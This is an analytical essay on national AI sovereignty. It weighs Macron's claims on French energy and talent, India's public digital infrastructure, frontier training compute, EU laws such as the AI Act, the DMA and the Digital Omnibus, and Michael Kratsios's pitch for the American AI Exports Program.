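### Electricity and engineers

Energy is the strongest part of the French case. Macron said that France had exported 90 terawatt-hours of low-carbon electricity the previous year, which is accurate. Spread evenly over the 8,760 hours of a year, that is

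$$\frac{90{,}000\ \text{GWh}}{8{,}760\ \text{h}} \approx 10.3\ \text{GW}$$

The surplus could in principle run all of the nearly 8 gigawatts that Europe 2031 forecasts for France in 2031. But it shrinks on cold winter evenings, when French homes use a lot of electric heating, and data centres need power at all hours. Grid connections can also take years, although Macron said in Paris that the government had already identified 35 sites. He put the nuclear share of French electricity at more than 75%, but it is about two-thirds, with hydropower, wind and solar supplying most of the rest. France imports its uranium, but it buys from several countries and can store years' worth of fuel, so a hostile supplier would have little leverage.

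His figures for talent were less precise. He said India had 500,000 engineers and "the second largest developer community in the world", but GitHub, a code-sharing platform, counts more than 20 million Indian developers, so these cannot be the same group. He said in Paris that the number of data scientists trained in AI in France would rise from 40,000 to 100,000 a year. Hugging Face, one of the French successes he named in New Delhi, has French founders but is headquartered in New York. France trains excellent researchers but has had difficulty keeping them. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start a research company in Paris, is an encouraging exception.

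### India's cheaper route

India is spending much less than France hopes to attract. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, has a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years. Some of it pays for cheap access to the 38,000 GPUs that Macron praised. Private Indian cloud companies own most of these chips, and government subsidies bring the price down to about 65 rupees (70 US cents) an hour. Start-ups, universities and public bodies have to apply for time on them, and not every start-up gets it, although Macron said India had provided the GPUs "to every startup in the country".

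He also said India had built "the first government-funded AI". Taken literally, this is wrong. A state-funded institute in the United Arab Emirates released its Falcon models in 2023, and Singapore has put about $52 million into models for South-East Asian languages.

Small models suit many of India's needs. A model with 3 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up 1.5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary smartphone. Even without a signal, a farmer could ask it about a crop disease at almost no cost per question, and no foreign company could switch it off. But the phone would almost certainly run Google's Android, and a model this small makes more mistakes than a larger one, especially on unfamiliar problems.

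Some Indian models are large. The day before Macron spoke, Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up, presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in New Delhi. At two bytes per parameter, the larger one takes up 210 gigabytes, far too much for a phone. The government had given Sarvam subsidised use of 4,096 Nvidia H100s. If Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China in October, every Indian model that Artificial Analysis had tested was behind it, and so far behind Claude Opus 5.5. India is strongest in speech and text in its own languages, which general tests barely measure.

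India's digital public infrastructure is a better basis for independence than its models. Besides digital identity and payments, it includes secure storage for official documents and a system that lets people share their financial data with a lender of their choice. A government that runs these systems decides which AI services can connect to them and can replace one model with another. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* describes three degrees of control. India controls its data rules and public systems, steers investment in compute and models, and accepts that it depends on others for chips, energy and the largest data centres.

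The payment network shows the value and limits of this approach. The public system belongs to India, but two American-controlled apps, Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe, handle more than 80% of the transactions. Indians can switch apps without changing banks, so neither company can charge much or cut anyone off. If India connects AI services to its public systems in the same way, it could use mostly American suppliers without depending on any one of them.

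### Whether the smartest AI is the most expensive

Macron argued for a cheaper route by saying that "the smartest AI is not the most expensive". He added that the important thing was to have "the best people" build it for a suitable purpose. His point about purpose is easy to accept, since a hospital that needs discharge letters would waste money on a model that can prove theorems. It is less clear whether a developer with far less money can build a model as capable as the best ones.

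The best recent evidence in his favour comes from Anthropic, one of the leading companies. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same compute, had been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Kaplan said that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

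Mistral is not very far below that level. The Taiwanese report says that Large 4 took about two months to train, or 5.2 million seconds. Each of its 3,800 GPUs can do about $5 \times 10^{15}$ 8-bit operations per second, so the most they could have done is

$$3{,}800 \times 5 \times 10^{15} \times 5.2 \times 10^{6} \approx 10^{26}$$

Real training runs achieve perhaps a third of the theoretical maximum, which gives about $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Renting those GPUs at $4 an hour would have cost about $22 million, less than 1% of the money Mistral raised in September. A Claude model trained with just under $10^{26}$ operations would have used about three times as much compute as Large 4. This estimate is rough, but the difference is small for an industry whose compute has grown several-fold a year. Most of Anthropic's lead over Mistral probably comes from better methods and data.

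*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer whose methods are one year out of date needs six times as much compute to keep up, and one that is two years behind needs 36 times as much. This supports Macron's point about "the best people", because a small team with excellent ideas can make up for a large shortage of chips.

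But finding better methods takes compute too. Although the final training run of a leading model may be fairly cheap, the research behind it is extremely expensive because researchers have to train many experimental models to learn which ideas work, and most ideas fail. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so his account also supports the other side of the argument. The GPUs that trained Large 4 are equivalent to about 9,600 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million at the end of 2025, more than 120 times as many.

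Macron's claim therefore holds much better for followers than for leaders. Methods spread through published papers, open-weight models and engineers who change jobs, so a company willing to stay some months behind can skip many of the leaders' failed experiments. Mistral and several Chinese developers work largely in this way. This approach gives France and India good models at a reasonable price, as long as the leaders' methods keep spreading. If Anthropic and OpenAI become more secretive, or use their own models to speed up research, following them will get harder.

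### Managed interdependence

In their report for two think tanks, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels, Tanner and colleagues conclude that control over every layer of the AI stack is "structurally infeasible" for almost every country. Different countries dominate different layers, and in most layers the largest producers have the lowest costs. Even the United States relies on Taiwanese factories and on minerals refined in China. If every government tried to build the whole stack, they would duplicate one another's investments and leave some data centres half empty. In September the Carnegie Endowment also called self-sufficiency "a logistical impossibility for most countries" and preferred to define sovereignty as the ability to make real choices while depending on others.

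The alternative that Tanner and colleagues propose is "managed interdependence", which has four steps:

1. Map the country's dependencies, layer by layer.
2. Choose the interventions that are feasible, given its strengths.
3. Diversify suppliers and partners.
4. Use technical standards, public purchasing and regulation to make sure that customers can switch suppliers.

They think most countries have the best chance of exercising sovereignty in applications, which they can adapt to their own laws and languages. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary on the New Delhi summit, presents India as a pragmatic example because it builds on its public systems rather than attempting a complete stack. Tanner and colleagues rank India among the countries with strengths in several layers, whereas France, counted separately from the EU, leads only in models.

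Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to both think tanks, and the recommendation not to build a full national stack suits these companies because they sell one. Tanner and colleagues say the donations did not influence their findings. The claim that building a full national stack is infeasible is sound regardless of the donations, since France has attracted well over €100 billion in pledges and still has no European supplier of advanced AI chips.

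Their remedy is more questionable, because interdependence can be one-sided. Losing its French customers would hardly affect Nvidia, while French AI would stop growing without Nvidia. Tanner and colleagues recommend using several cloud providers and writing safeguards into contracts, but concede that these measures have limits "under geopolitical stress". The order against Anthropic came four months later. Diversification protects against a government only if some of the suppliers are outside its reach. If a French bank had divided its work among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all three would have been subject to orders from the same government.

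To manage its dependence, the hospital in Lyon would keep its patient records in a format that any model can read and use the best American model for as long as it is available. It would also keep an open-weight model, perhaps one of Mistral's, on its own machines and use it for the discharge letters for a week each year to make sure the switch works. This would cost some money and slightly reduce quality. After about five years, the machines would wear out, and the hospital would have to order new GPUs from an American company.

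## What European rules do about large technology companies

In New Delhi, Macron said Europe is "a space for innovation and investment, but it is a safe ...", and that "safe spaces win in the long run". In Digital Watch's transcript, he supports this only by saying that Europeans are building a competitive AI industry while protecting people's data. The Irish Examiner reported that he was answering American critics such as Sriram Krishnan, who had complained about laws that were not "conducive to an entrepreneur who wants to build innovative technology".

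That exchange was about whether rules slow companies down. The AI Act does little to stop the largest companies from becoming too powerful, which is a separate issue. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which Macron did not mention, does more, but it does not yet cover the cloud services that most AI runs on.

### American threats over European law

The American government had both complained about red tape and threatened retaliation. In August 2025 Trump threatened substantial extra tariffs, and limits on purchases of American chips, for countries that kept digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. On 5 December the European Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Eleven days later the US Trade Representative warned that European service companies could face fees or restrictions in the United States, and named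 several, including SAP and Mistral.

On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a French former European commissioner who helped create the Digital Services Act. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the government would no longer tolerate "egregious acts of extraterritorial censorship". Macron called the visa bans intimidation and coercion aimed at European digital sovereignty. Il Sole 24 Ore's *India AI Impact Summit* predicted that Macron's position on regulation would bring him into conflict with Trump's United States.

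The charge of censorship does not fit the fine against X very well. The Commission objected to misleading verification badges, an inadequate database of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. It did not order X to remove any post. The criticism that the rules are extraterritorial is stronger. The Digital Services Act covers services offered in the EU, but a platform may find it cheaper to apply one set of content rules everywhere, and an American user could then lose a post because of a European law. Applying the rules worldwide would be the company's choice, but the law would have given it an incentive to do so.

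Trump also accused the rules of discriminating against American companies. Most of the companies the DMA covers are American, but its criteria are size and number of users, and it also covers ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The German fashion retailer Zalando falls under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act and has gone to court to contest this. Any law aimed at the largest technology companies will mostly affect American companies as long as the largest are American. European politicians weaken this defence when they present the same laws as a way to become independent of the United States.

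The threat to withhold chips matters most for Macron's argument because Europe's dependence on American GPUs gives Washington a way to influence European law. By the time of his speech, Trump had not imposed a tariff specifically over a digital law, and the Commission was still fining American companies. But the fines it imposed in April 2025 for breaking the DMA, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, were each less than 0.2% of the company's annual revenue.

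### Risk and training compute

Four EU laws bear on large technology companies, and each has its own trigger.

| Law | What triggers it | Main duties | Maximum fine, as a share of worldwide turnover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, extra duties for the most capable models | More than $10^{25}$ training operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | 3% |
| Digital Markets Act | Company size and number of EU users | Treat rivals fairly, let customers move their data | 10%, or 20% for repeated breaches |
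| Digital Services Act, strictest tier | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce risks to society, open data to researchers | 6% |
| Merger Regulation | Turnover of the merging companies | Wait for approval before completing the deal | 10% |

The AI Act took effect in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job candidates or deciding who gets a loan. For some other systems, users only have to be told that they are dealing with AI, and most systems face no new requirements at all. The hospital chatbot in Lyon, which only drafts discharge letters, would probably not count as high-risk. A system that decided which emergency patients to treat first would, whatever the size of the company that made it.

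Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Every developer must document its model and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-weight models. If training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is capable enough or has enough users.

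When negotiators settled on this number in 2023, very few models exceeded it, and the companies behind them were among the richest in the industry. Since then, training has become much cheaper. Mistral's Large 4 took roughly $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, at a cost of about $22 million in rented GPUs. At the same price, a developer would reach the threshold after spending

$$\frac{\$22\ \text{million}}{3} \approx \$7\ \text{million}$$

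A well-funded start-up can afford that. The extra duties still apply mostly to the largest developers, because they train the most models of this kind, but based on these figures, the duties apply to Mistral too.

Complying with the AI Act does not reduce a company's market power. A company that owned every AI chip in the world could meet the Act's requirements by testing its models thoroughly and writing good reports. The Act may even help customers trust a large company, which is good for safety but does not give them another supplier.

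### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

The EU adopted the Digital Markets Act (DMA) to address online markets in which one company runs the marketplace and competes in it. Amazon, for example, sells its own goods next to those of independent sellers and can see what sells well. Under older competition law, the Commission had to prove abuse case by case, often over many years. The DMA sets standing rules for "gatekeepers", large companies whose services other businesses need in order to reach their customers.

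1. It offers at least one of ten kinds of "core platform service". Search engines, social networks, operating systems, online marketplaces, virtual assistants and cloud computing are all on the list.
2. It is large. It must have had at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover for three years or a market value of at least €75 billion, and must offer the service in at least three member states.
3. The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU, and has had them for three years.
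4. The company notifies the Commission, which has 45 working days to designate it. The company can argue that the service is not really a gateway despite its size, as Microsoft did successfully for its search engine, Bing.
5. After designation, it has six months to comply for that service.

The Commission designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as gatekeepers in September 2023 and added the travel site Booking.com in 2024. Each designation covers specific services. Amazon is a gatekeeper for its marketplace and Microsoft for Windows, but so far neither has been designated for its cloud services.

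Generative AI is not one of the ten services. A chatbot could count as a virtual assistant or, if it searches the web, as a search engine. ChatGPT has enough users, but the third step requires three years of high use, which is a long time in an industry whose leading products change every few months. The Commission can act earlier, but only after an investigation.

The DMA also affects AI through services it already covers. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI assistants access to the Android features that its own assistant uses, and how it must share search data with competitors. This could help small developers more than any safety rule, because an assistant that cannot respond to a voice command or open other apps on a phone will struggle against Google's, even if its model is better.

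### Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure are the largest cloud services in the EU, but neither meets the DMA's numerical tests. A bank may run its entire website on AWS, but the bank's customers never deal with Amazon directly, so they are hard to count as Amazon's users. *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* (Manganelli, 2026) argues that this problem is structural. The DMA was designed for platforms that stand between two groups, such as buyers and sellers, whereas a cloud company is more like a supplier at the start of a pipeline.

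Under the DMA, the Commission can also investigate a service below the thresholds and designate its owner anyway, based on evidence such as the company's size and the cost of switching. It opened such investigations into AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025. A third investigation concerns whether the DMA's existing duties suit cloud computing.

On 25 June 2026 the Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that, in its preliminary view, they should be designated as gatekeepers for their cloud services. According to the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), both had led the market for years, their investment had outpaced that of competitors, and customers found it expensive to leave. The Commission said AI had made this worse, because the choice of AI tools had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement"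 and the two companies were capturing much of the new demand. Foo, reporting for Reuters, called the move into cloud infrastructure a significant expansion of a law that regulators had so far used against search engines, social media and app stores.

The Commission's final decision is late. In October, Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission had drafted a decision and planned to adopt it in November, though the date could slip. On 6 December, Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, wrote that two unnamed sources had told Reuters the designations were coming, but that the Commission had not confirmed them. If the Commission adopts the designations in December, the two companies will have until about June 2027 to comply.

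AWS objects that the EU already regulates the cloud through its Data Act and that more rules could deter investment. It has a point about the overlap, because the Data Act will forbid cloud companies to charge customers for moving to a competitor from 12 January 2027. But these charges are often a small part of the cost of leaving. A company that has built its software around Amazon's databases and AI tools may need months of engineering work to rebuild it elsewhere. The DMA's requirements on data and on working with rival services could reduce that work. Its ban on favouring one's own products could also help independent AI developers that sell through these clouds.

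Designation would still leave much of the market untouched. Google, the largest owner of AI compute, is not part of the cloud investigations. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft would have to sell a data centre or build fewer. No European competition rule could have overridden the American order against Claude Fable 5 in June. The hospital in Lyon would find it easier to leave AWS, but it would still need to find another provider.

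### Platforms and mergers

The Digital Services Act covers how platforms affect their users and public debate. Its strictest tier applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess whether their design spreads illegal content or harms children, and submit to independent audits. This is the law closest to Macron's demand for transparent algorithms. It holds large companies accountable for some of their influence, but it does not aim to shrink them or help their competitors.

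Merger control lets the Commission prevent concentration by blocking takeovers that would harm competition, but AI companies have often joined forces without a takeover. Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, but in 2024 the Commission concluded that Microsoft had not acquired control, so the merger rules did not apply. That year Microsoft also hired most of the staff of another developer, Inflection, and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models.

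The Commission thought the Inflection deal amounted to a merger, but Inflection had too little turnover for an ordinary EU review. Seven member states had asked the Commission to examine it anyway, but withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled, in an unrelated case, that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. A young AI company can have excellent researchers and almost no sales, so a test based on turnover will miss some of the most important deals.

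### Public money for European clouds

On 3 June 2026 the Commission published its newest proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act, as part of a "technological sovereignty" package that also covers chips, open-source software and energy. Companies would get data centre permits more quickly, and public bodies would have to consider who controls a cloud service before buying it. According to AlgeriaTech, the proposal has four levels of sovereignty, and American hyperscalers could lose access to sensitive contracts unless they restructured their European operations. The rules would start to apply in 2029.

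France already has similar rules in its SecNumCloud standard, which the government uses for sensitive public data. No single non-European shareholder may own more than 24% of a provider, and non-European shareholders together may own no more than 39%. These limits protect a service against foreign owners but still allow foreign technology. In December 2025 S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, obtained the qualification for a cloud that runs on Google's software.

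A Europe-wide version could have the same gap. In TechRadar's *A major shift in how Europe approaches technological sovereignty*, CISPE, a trade association of cloud providers, worries that loopholes would let American hyperscalers carry on as before. CADE's *EU proposes Cloud and AI Development Act to boost tech sovereignty* notes that the Commission also wants the market to stay open to international partners. Sovereignty and openness conflict whenever the best offer comes from an American company. A strict standard would guarantee European providers customers, but a public hospital might have to pay more for a service with fewer features.

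The proposal is far from becoming law. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) lists it under the ordinary procedure, in which Parliament and the member states have equal say and can both amend the text. The law firm Akin Gump expects adoption in 2027, according to its *EU Tech Package Unveiled*.

The package's funding is also uncertain. It includes €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €100 billion for cloud services, AI and gigafactories, but Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that most of the sums are targets for money the Commission hopes to mobilise. The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, considered the package an important step towards independence but thought some of its provisions could have been more ambitious.

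### What France asked for

France has repeatedly tried to soften the AI Act. In November 2023, during the final negotiations, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for developers of general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Hadrien Pouget wrote in a Carnegie Endowment commentary that France had almost stopped the law from passing. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of Ifri told RFI that France had "wanted to protect this French nugget", referring to the AI company Mistral, which was then only a few months old. After the negotiators reached a deal, Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

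When Macron called for simpler rules at the Paris summit in February 2025, von der Leyen agreed. DW reports that she wanted to cut bureaucracy because Europe risked falling behind the United States and China. That July, Mistral's Arthur Mensch and dozens of other European executives called for a two-year pause in much of the AI Act. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November, France and Germany asked for a 12-month delay to the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems.

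The Commission published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus, the next day. The final amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, a week before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates. Rules for uses such as recruitment and credit moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Rules for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Both delays gave France the year it had asked for, and the first was four months longer.

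There was a practical case for waiting because companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards that the European standards bodies had not finished writing. Without the standards, a small maker of recruitment software would have had to hire lawyers to guess what the law required. Civil-society groups replied that people who had lost a job or a loan because of a faulty system would have to wait longer for protection, and that a second delay would be easier to obtain than the first.

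The Omnibus did little to ease the rules for the largest AI developers. It kept the extra duties for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. Companies that sell or use AI in hiring, banking and medicine gained the most time to comply, and many of them are European. The Omnibus also banned apps that create fake nude images of real people, which matches what Macron said in New Delhi about protecting children.

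Macron's record fits the speech if "not blindly focused on regulation" means Europe is willing to relax its rules. It fits less well with the idea that strict rules are a competitive advantage, since he has spent years asking for weaker ones whenever they affected French developers. France has been much keener on the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which mostly bind foreign companies. An American trade official would call that protectionism. Macron could reply that Google and Meta have market power to abuse and Mistral does not, so a law about market power ought to treat them differently.

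### Whether regulation protects the largest companies

In Paris, Vance argued that heavy regulation helps companies that already lead the market. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best test of this claim because it has applied to companies of all sizes since 25 May 2018. It restricts how they collect and use personal data, and fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied its effects in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). Most websites use outside vendors for jobs such as placing advertisements, measuring traffic and hosting videos. The researchers recorded which vendors appeared on more than 27,000 popular websites before and after the law began to apply. Within a week, the websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so concentration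 in the vendor market rose by 17% on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Google and Facebook gained the most in relative terms.

This probably happens because website owners share responsibility for what their vendors do with personal data. Checking 20 vendors is expensive, and an owner may trust Google's lawyers to keep the company within the law. Smaller vendors then lose business even if they comply just as well.

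By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and the overall concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, but the change persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. The study counted websites, not revenue, so it cannot show how much money moved to Google.

Other research has reached similar conclusions. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), by Christian Peukert and colleagues, tracked more than 110,000 websites for a year before the GDPR took effect and six months after. All the large vendors lost business, but Google lost relatively little, so its market share grew in advertising and analytics. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janßen and colleagues, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect, and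 new releases fell by half. Some of the lost apps were probably careless with data or hardly used, but the fall in new apps is harder to dismiss because nobody can know in advance which of them would have succeeded.

Vance's argument is therefore well founded for laws that impose similar costs on every company. Suppose testing and documenting a large model costs €10 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a developer that earns €1 billion and 0.02% for one that earns €50 billion. The AI Act reduces this disadvantage a little by setting lower maximum fines for small companies and letting them document their systems more simply. But the threshold for its strictest model rules depends on training compute alone. Legislators could add a minimum revenue, which would exempt a new developer of a large model until it earned enough to pay for compliance.

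The DMA puts nearly all of its duties on the largest companies, and it is having some of the intended effect. Since March 2024 Apple has had to offer new iPhone users in the EU a choice of browsers, and Mozilla reported that daily use of its Firefox browser on iPhones then roughly doubled in Germany and France. Firefox started from a very small share, so the change had little effect on Apple's Safari. Google, meanwhile, says that changes to its search results under the DMA cut free clicks to the websites of airlines and hotels by up to 30%, with much of the traffic going to large booking sites. Google has an interest in making the law look bad, but the result is plausible, because a rule that weakens one powerful intermediary can help the next most powerful one. One of the beneficiaries was Booking.com, which is now also a gatekeeper under the DMA.

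## The American case for sovereignty built on American technology

Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, addressed the New Delhi summit the morning after Macron. He never mentioned the French president, but he used two ideas that French governments have promoted for years, sovereignty and strategic autonomy, to argue that countries should buy American AI.

### Kratsios's speech

Kratsios began with the size of the American AI industry. In the White House's text, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he says that the largest American AI and chip companies are each worth more than all the companies in the FTSE 100, Britain's main share index, combined. He said that the four biggest spenders planned to spend nearly $700 billion that year, and that a billion people used the leading American AI platforms, more than three-quarters of them outside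 the United States. Macron had said that no country was bound to be a mere market for foreign AI, but Kratsios treated the number of foreign users as proof that American AI was good.

He said American companies were "winning on the merits" in open competition. The steep fall in AI prices supports that claim. But American companies can also raise money in the world's deepest capital markets, and their government helps them sell abroad, much as Macron helps sell Rafale jets.

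Kratsios dismissed foreign competitors. When other countries claimed breakthroughs, he said, American companies recognised "the tell-tale signs of American innovation". He was probably alluding to distillation, in which developers train their models on the answers of American ones. Macron had cited DeepSeek the day before as a sign of real competition.

Kratsios thought the summits' name changes, from safety to action to impact, might be mostly cosmetic, because too many international forums still had "a general atmosphere of fear". He compared AI to nuclear power, which he said the world had abandoned for decades. France does not fit this claim well, since it gets most of its electricity from a heavily regulated nuclear industry. He also argued, as Vance had in Paris, that focusing on speculative risks entrenches the leading companies.

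His main argument was that real sovereignty meant "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". "Complete technological self-containment is unrealistic for any country," he said, because the AI stack is too complex. A government that waited until it had built everything itself would fall behind and probably fail anyway. A country should therefore adopt the best components available now, while its own leading companies worked on theirs.

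Finally, Kratsios said that governance "must be local", because rules should reflect the needs of particular people, and that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The country still endorsed the summit's non-binding declaration. Kratsios did want American laws to protect children, workers and intellectual property, and he preferred rules for particular sectors and uses to rules for AI in general.

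### The American AI Exports Program

The speech was also a sales pitch for the American AI Exports Program, which Trump had created by executive order in July 2025. Under the program, consortia of companies offer packages covering the whole AI stack. A health ministry, for example, could order the servers, the model, the security software and an application for writing discharge letters from one group of suppliers. American diplomats promote the packages that the Commerce Department approves.

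In New Delhi, Kratsios announced several additions, which the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes in more detail:

- **National Champions Initiative.** The Commerce Department will include a partner country's leading AI companies in the package for that country. An Indian speech model, for instance, could run on American servers in India.
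- **U.S. Tech Prosperity Corps.** The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, will recruit people with technical skills to help partner countries use AI in public services.
- **Financing.** The Treasury is starting a fund at the World Bank, and several American agencies, including the Export-Import Bank, are adding programs of their own.
- **AI Agent Standards Initiative.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology will help industry to develop standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, so that they are secure and work with one another.

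The volunteers and loans address a real problem. Kratsios said that developing countries lacked both the money for AI and the expertise to use it well, and were falling further behind. *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI*, an essay by a participant in the summit, pointed out that the volunteers and loans resemble the foreign aid the same administration had cut, most notably by dismantling USAID.

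The program has moved fairly quickly. The Commerce Department invited proposals on 1 April 2026 and received 78 by the deadline three months later, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) that this was three times the number officials had expected, and that they worried about having too few staff.

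On 16 November the department approved the first 33 consortia. By then the administration had begun to say "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, so the program is now called the American SI Exports Program. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a "menu" from which foreign governments can choose. A chosen package gets faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Since 30 November companies have also been able to apply for support for a single deal, without offering the whole stack.

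Approval does not mean anyone has bought the package. In June, *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned against using the program to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Salesforce, the American software company, is a possible example. It says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so some foreign sales credited to the program might have happened without it.

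A separate agreement with Qatar shows American terms more clearly. On 23 November the Commerce Department agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar by the end of 2028. The deal allots up to 100,000 of them to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres that American companies operate in Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). It also sets conditions on who may enter the data centres, who may use the chips remotely and how operators check their customers. American officials will monitor compliance.

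### Two ideas of sovereignty

| Question | Macron | Kratsios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full self-sufficiency | Not needed; foreign partners are welcome on fair terms | Unrealistic for any country |
| Chips | Buy American ones for now and make more in France | Buy American ones |
| Data centres and cloud | Build a European cloud, partly with foreign money | American companies build the infrastructure, and the partner country owns it |
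| Models | Develop European and Indian ones and use American ones alongside them | Adopt American ones while national ones develop |
| Very large companies | A reason for other countries to build their own industries | A sign of success |
| International rules | Write them with allies | Leave them to each country |

Macron and Kratsios agree on more than their tone suggests. Neither expects France or India to make its own advanced AI chips soon, and both want national companies to grow. They disagree mainly about timing. Macron wants a country to have a working alternative before it depends too heavily on American suppliers, so it can bargain with them. Kratsios would have the country rely on those suppliers first and develop an alternative later, when its hospitals and ministries may have little reason to switch.

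Kratsios and Macron also mean different things by control. Kratsios described it as ownership: "They build it; it's yours." For Macron it depends more on whether a country could refuse a bad offer. A ministry that owns its data centre but has only one possible supplier for its next chips may be in a weaker position than one that rents everything from three countries.

The American position is least consistent on rules. If governance should be local, the EU is entitled to an AI Act for its own market, yet Trump had threatened tariffs and limits on chip purchases over European digital laws. Kratsios could reply that a law stops being local once it changes what American companies do at home. But American export conditions also reach into other countries. The Qatar agreement determines who may use computers located in Qatar. The International Trade Administration quoted Commerce official William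 Kimmitt as wanting the world's AI infrastructure built on "American technology, standards, and values", though Kratsios had promised in New Delhi that the United States would not impose global standards. A small country probably has less influence over an American export licence than over a text it negotiates with a hundred other countries.

### Speed, cost and quality

Kratsios's best argument is about what is lost by waiting. Suppose the Lyon hospital has 200 doctors, and letting a chatbot draft discharge letters saves each of them half an hour a day, 220 working days a year. That is 22,000 hours a year. If the hospital waited three years for a fully European system, it would lose 66,000 hours of doctors' time to avoid a risk that might never materialise.

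The American products are also better for demanding work, as Claude Opus 5.5's wide lead over Mistral's Large 4 shows. Kratsios went further and said American services were more cost-effective for nearly every application. That is doubtful for simple work, which a free open-weight model can often do just as well.

*What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI* judged his basic diagnosis correct, because most countries would lose too much by waiting until they are self-sufficient. But hardly anyone in New Delhi was proposing to wait. The essay describes four views of sovereignty heard at the summit, and none required a country to build the whole stack before using AI. Macron was happy to use American models in the meantime.

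Rich countries can buy American systems while building their own, as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are doing with their national companies, Humain and G42. A poor country may have enough money to do only one. If it buys an American package, it may never build its own systems, although it might otherwise have had neither. For such a country, the realistic alternative to American AI is often Chinese AI.

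China's open-weight models are a problem for the American offer, even by Kratsios's definition of sovereignty, because a ministry can keep copies of them but can only rent access to a leading closed American model.

### Lock-in and withdrawal

A package that covers the whole stack saves a buyer from making the parts work together, but it can also make each part harder to replace. Kratsios said the United States was not pursuing "vendor-lock-in" and pointed to American open-source models. The National Champions Initiative could also help buyers avoid lock-in if it lets a country substitute a local model for an American one. That will depend on the contracts, because relying on a local product that works only on one American cloud would make it harder for a country to switch clouds.

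It is also unclear whether American companies want to sell what Kratsios promised. Hyperscalers and frontier developers earn most of their AI revenue by renting out services rather than selling infrastructure. Salesforce's package runs on its own cloud architecture. In Qatar, American companies will operate the data centres that house up to two-thirds of the chips. Many buyers may therefore get a data centre in their country and a subscription, rather than the ownership that "it's yours" implies.

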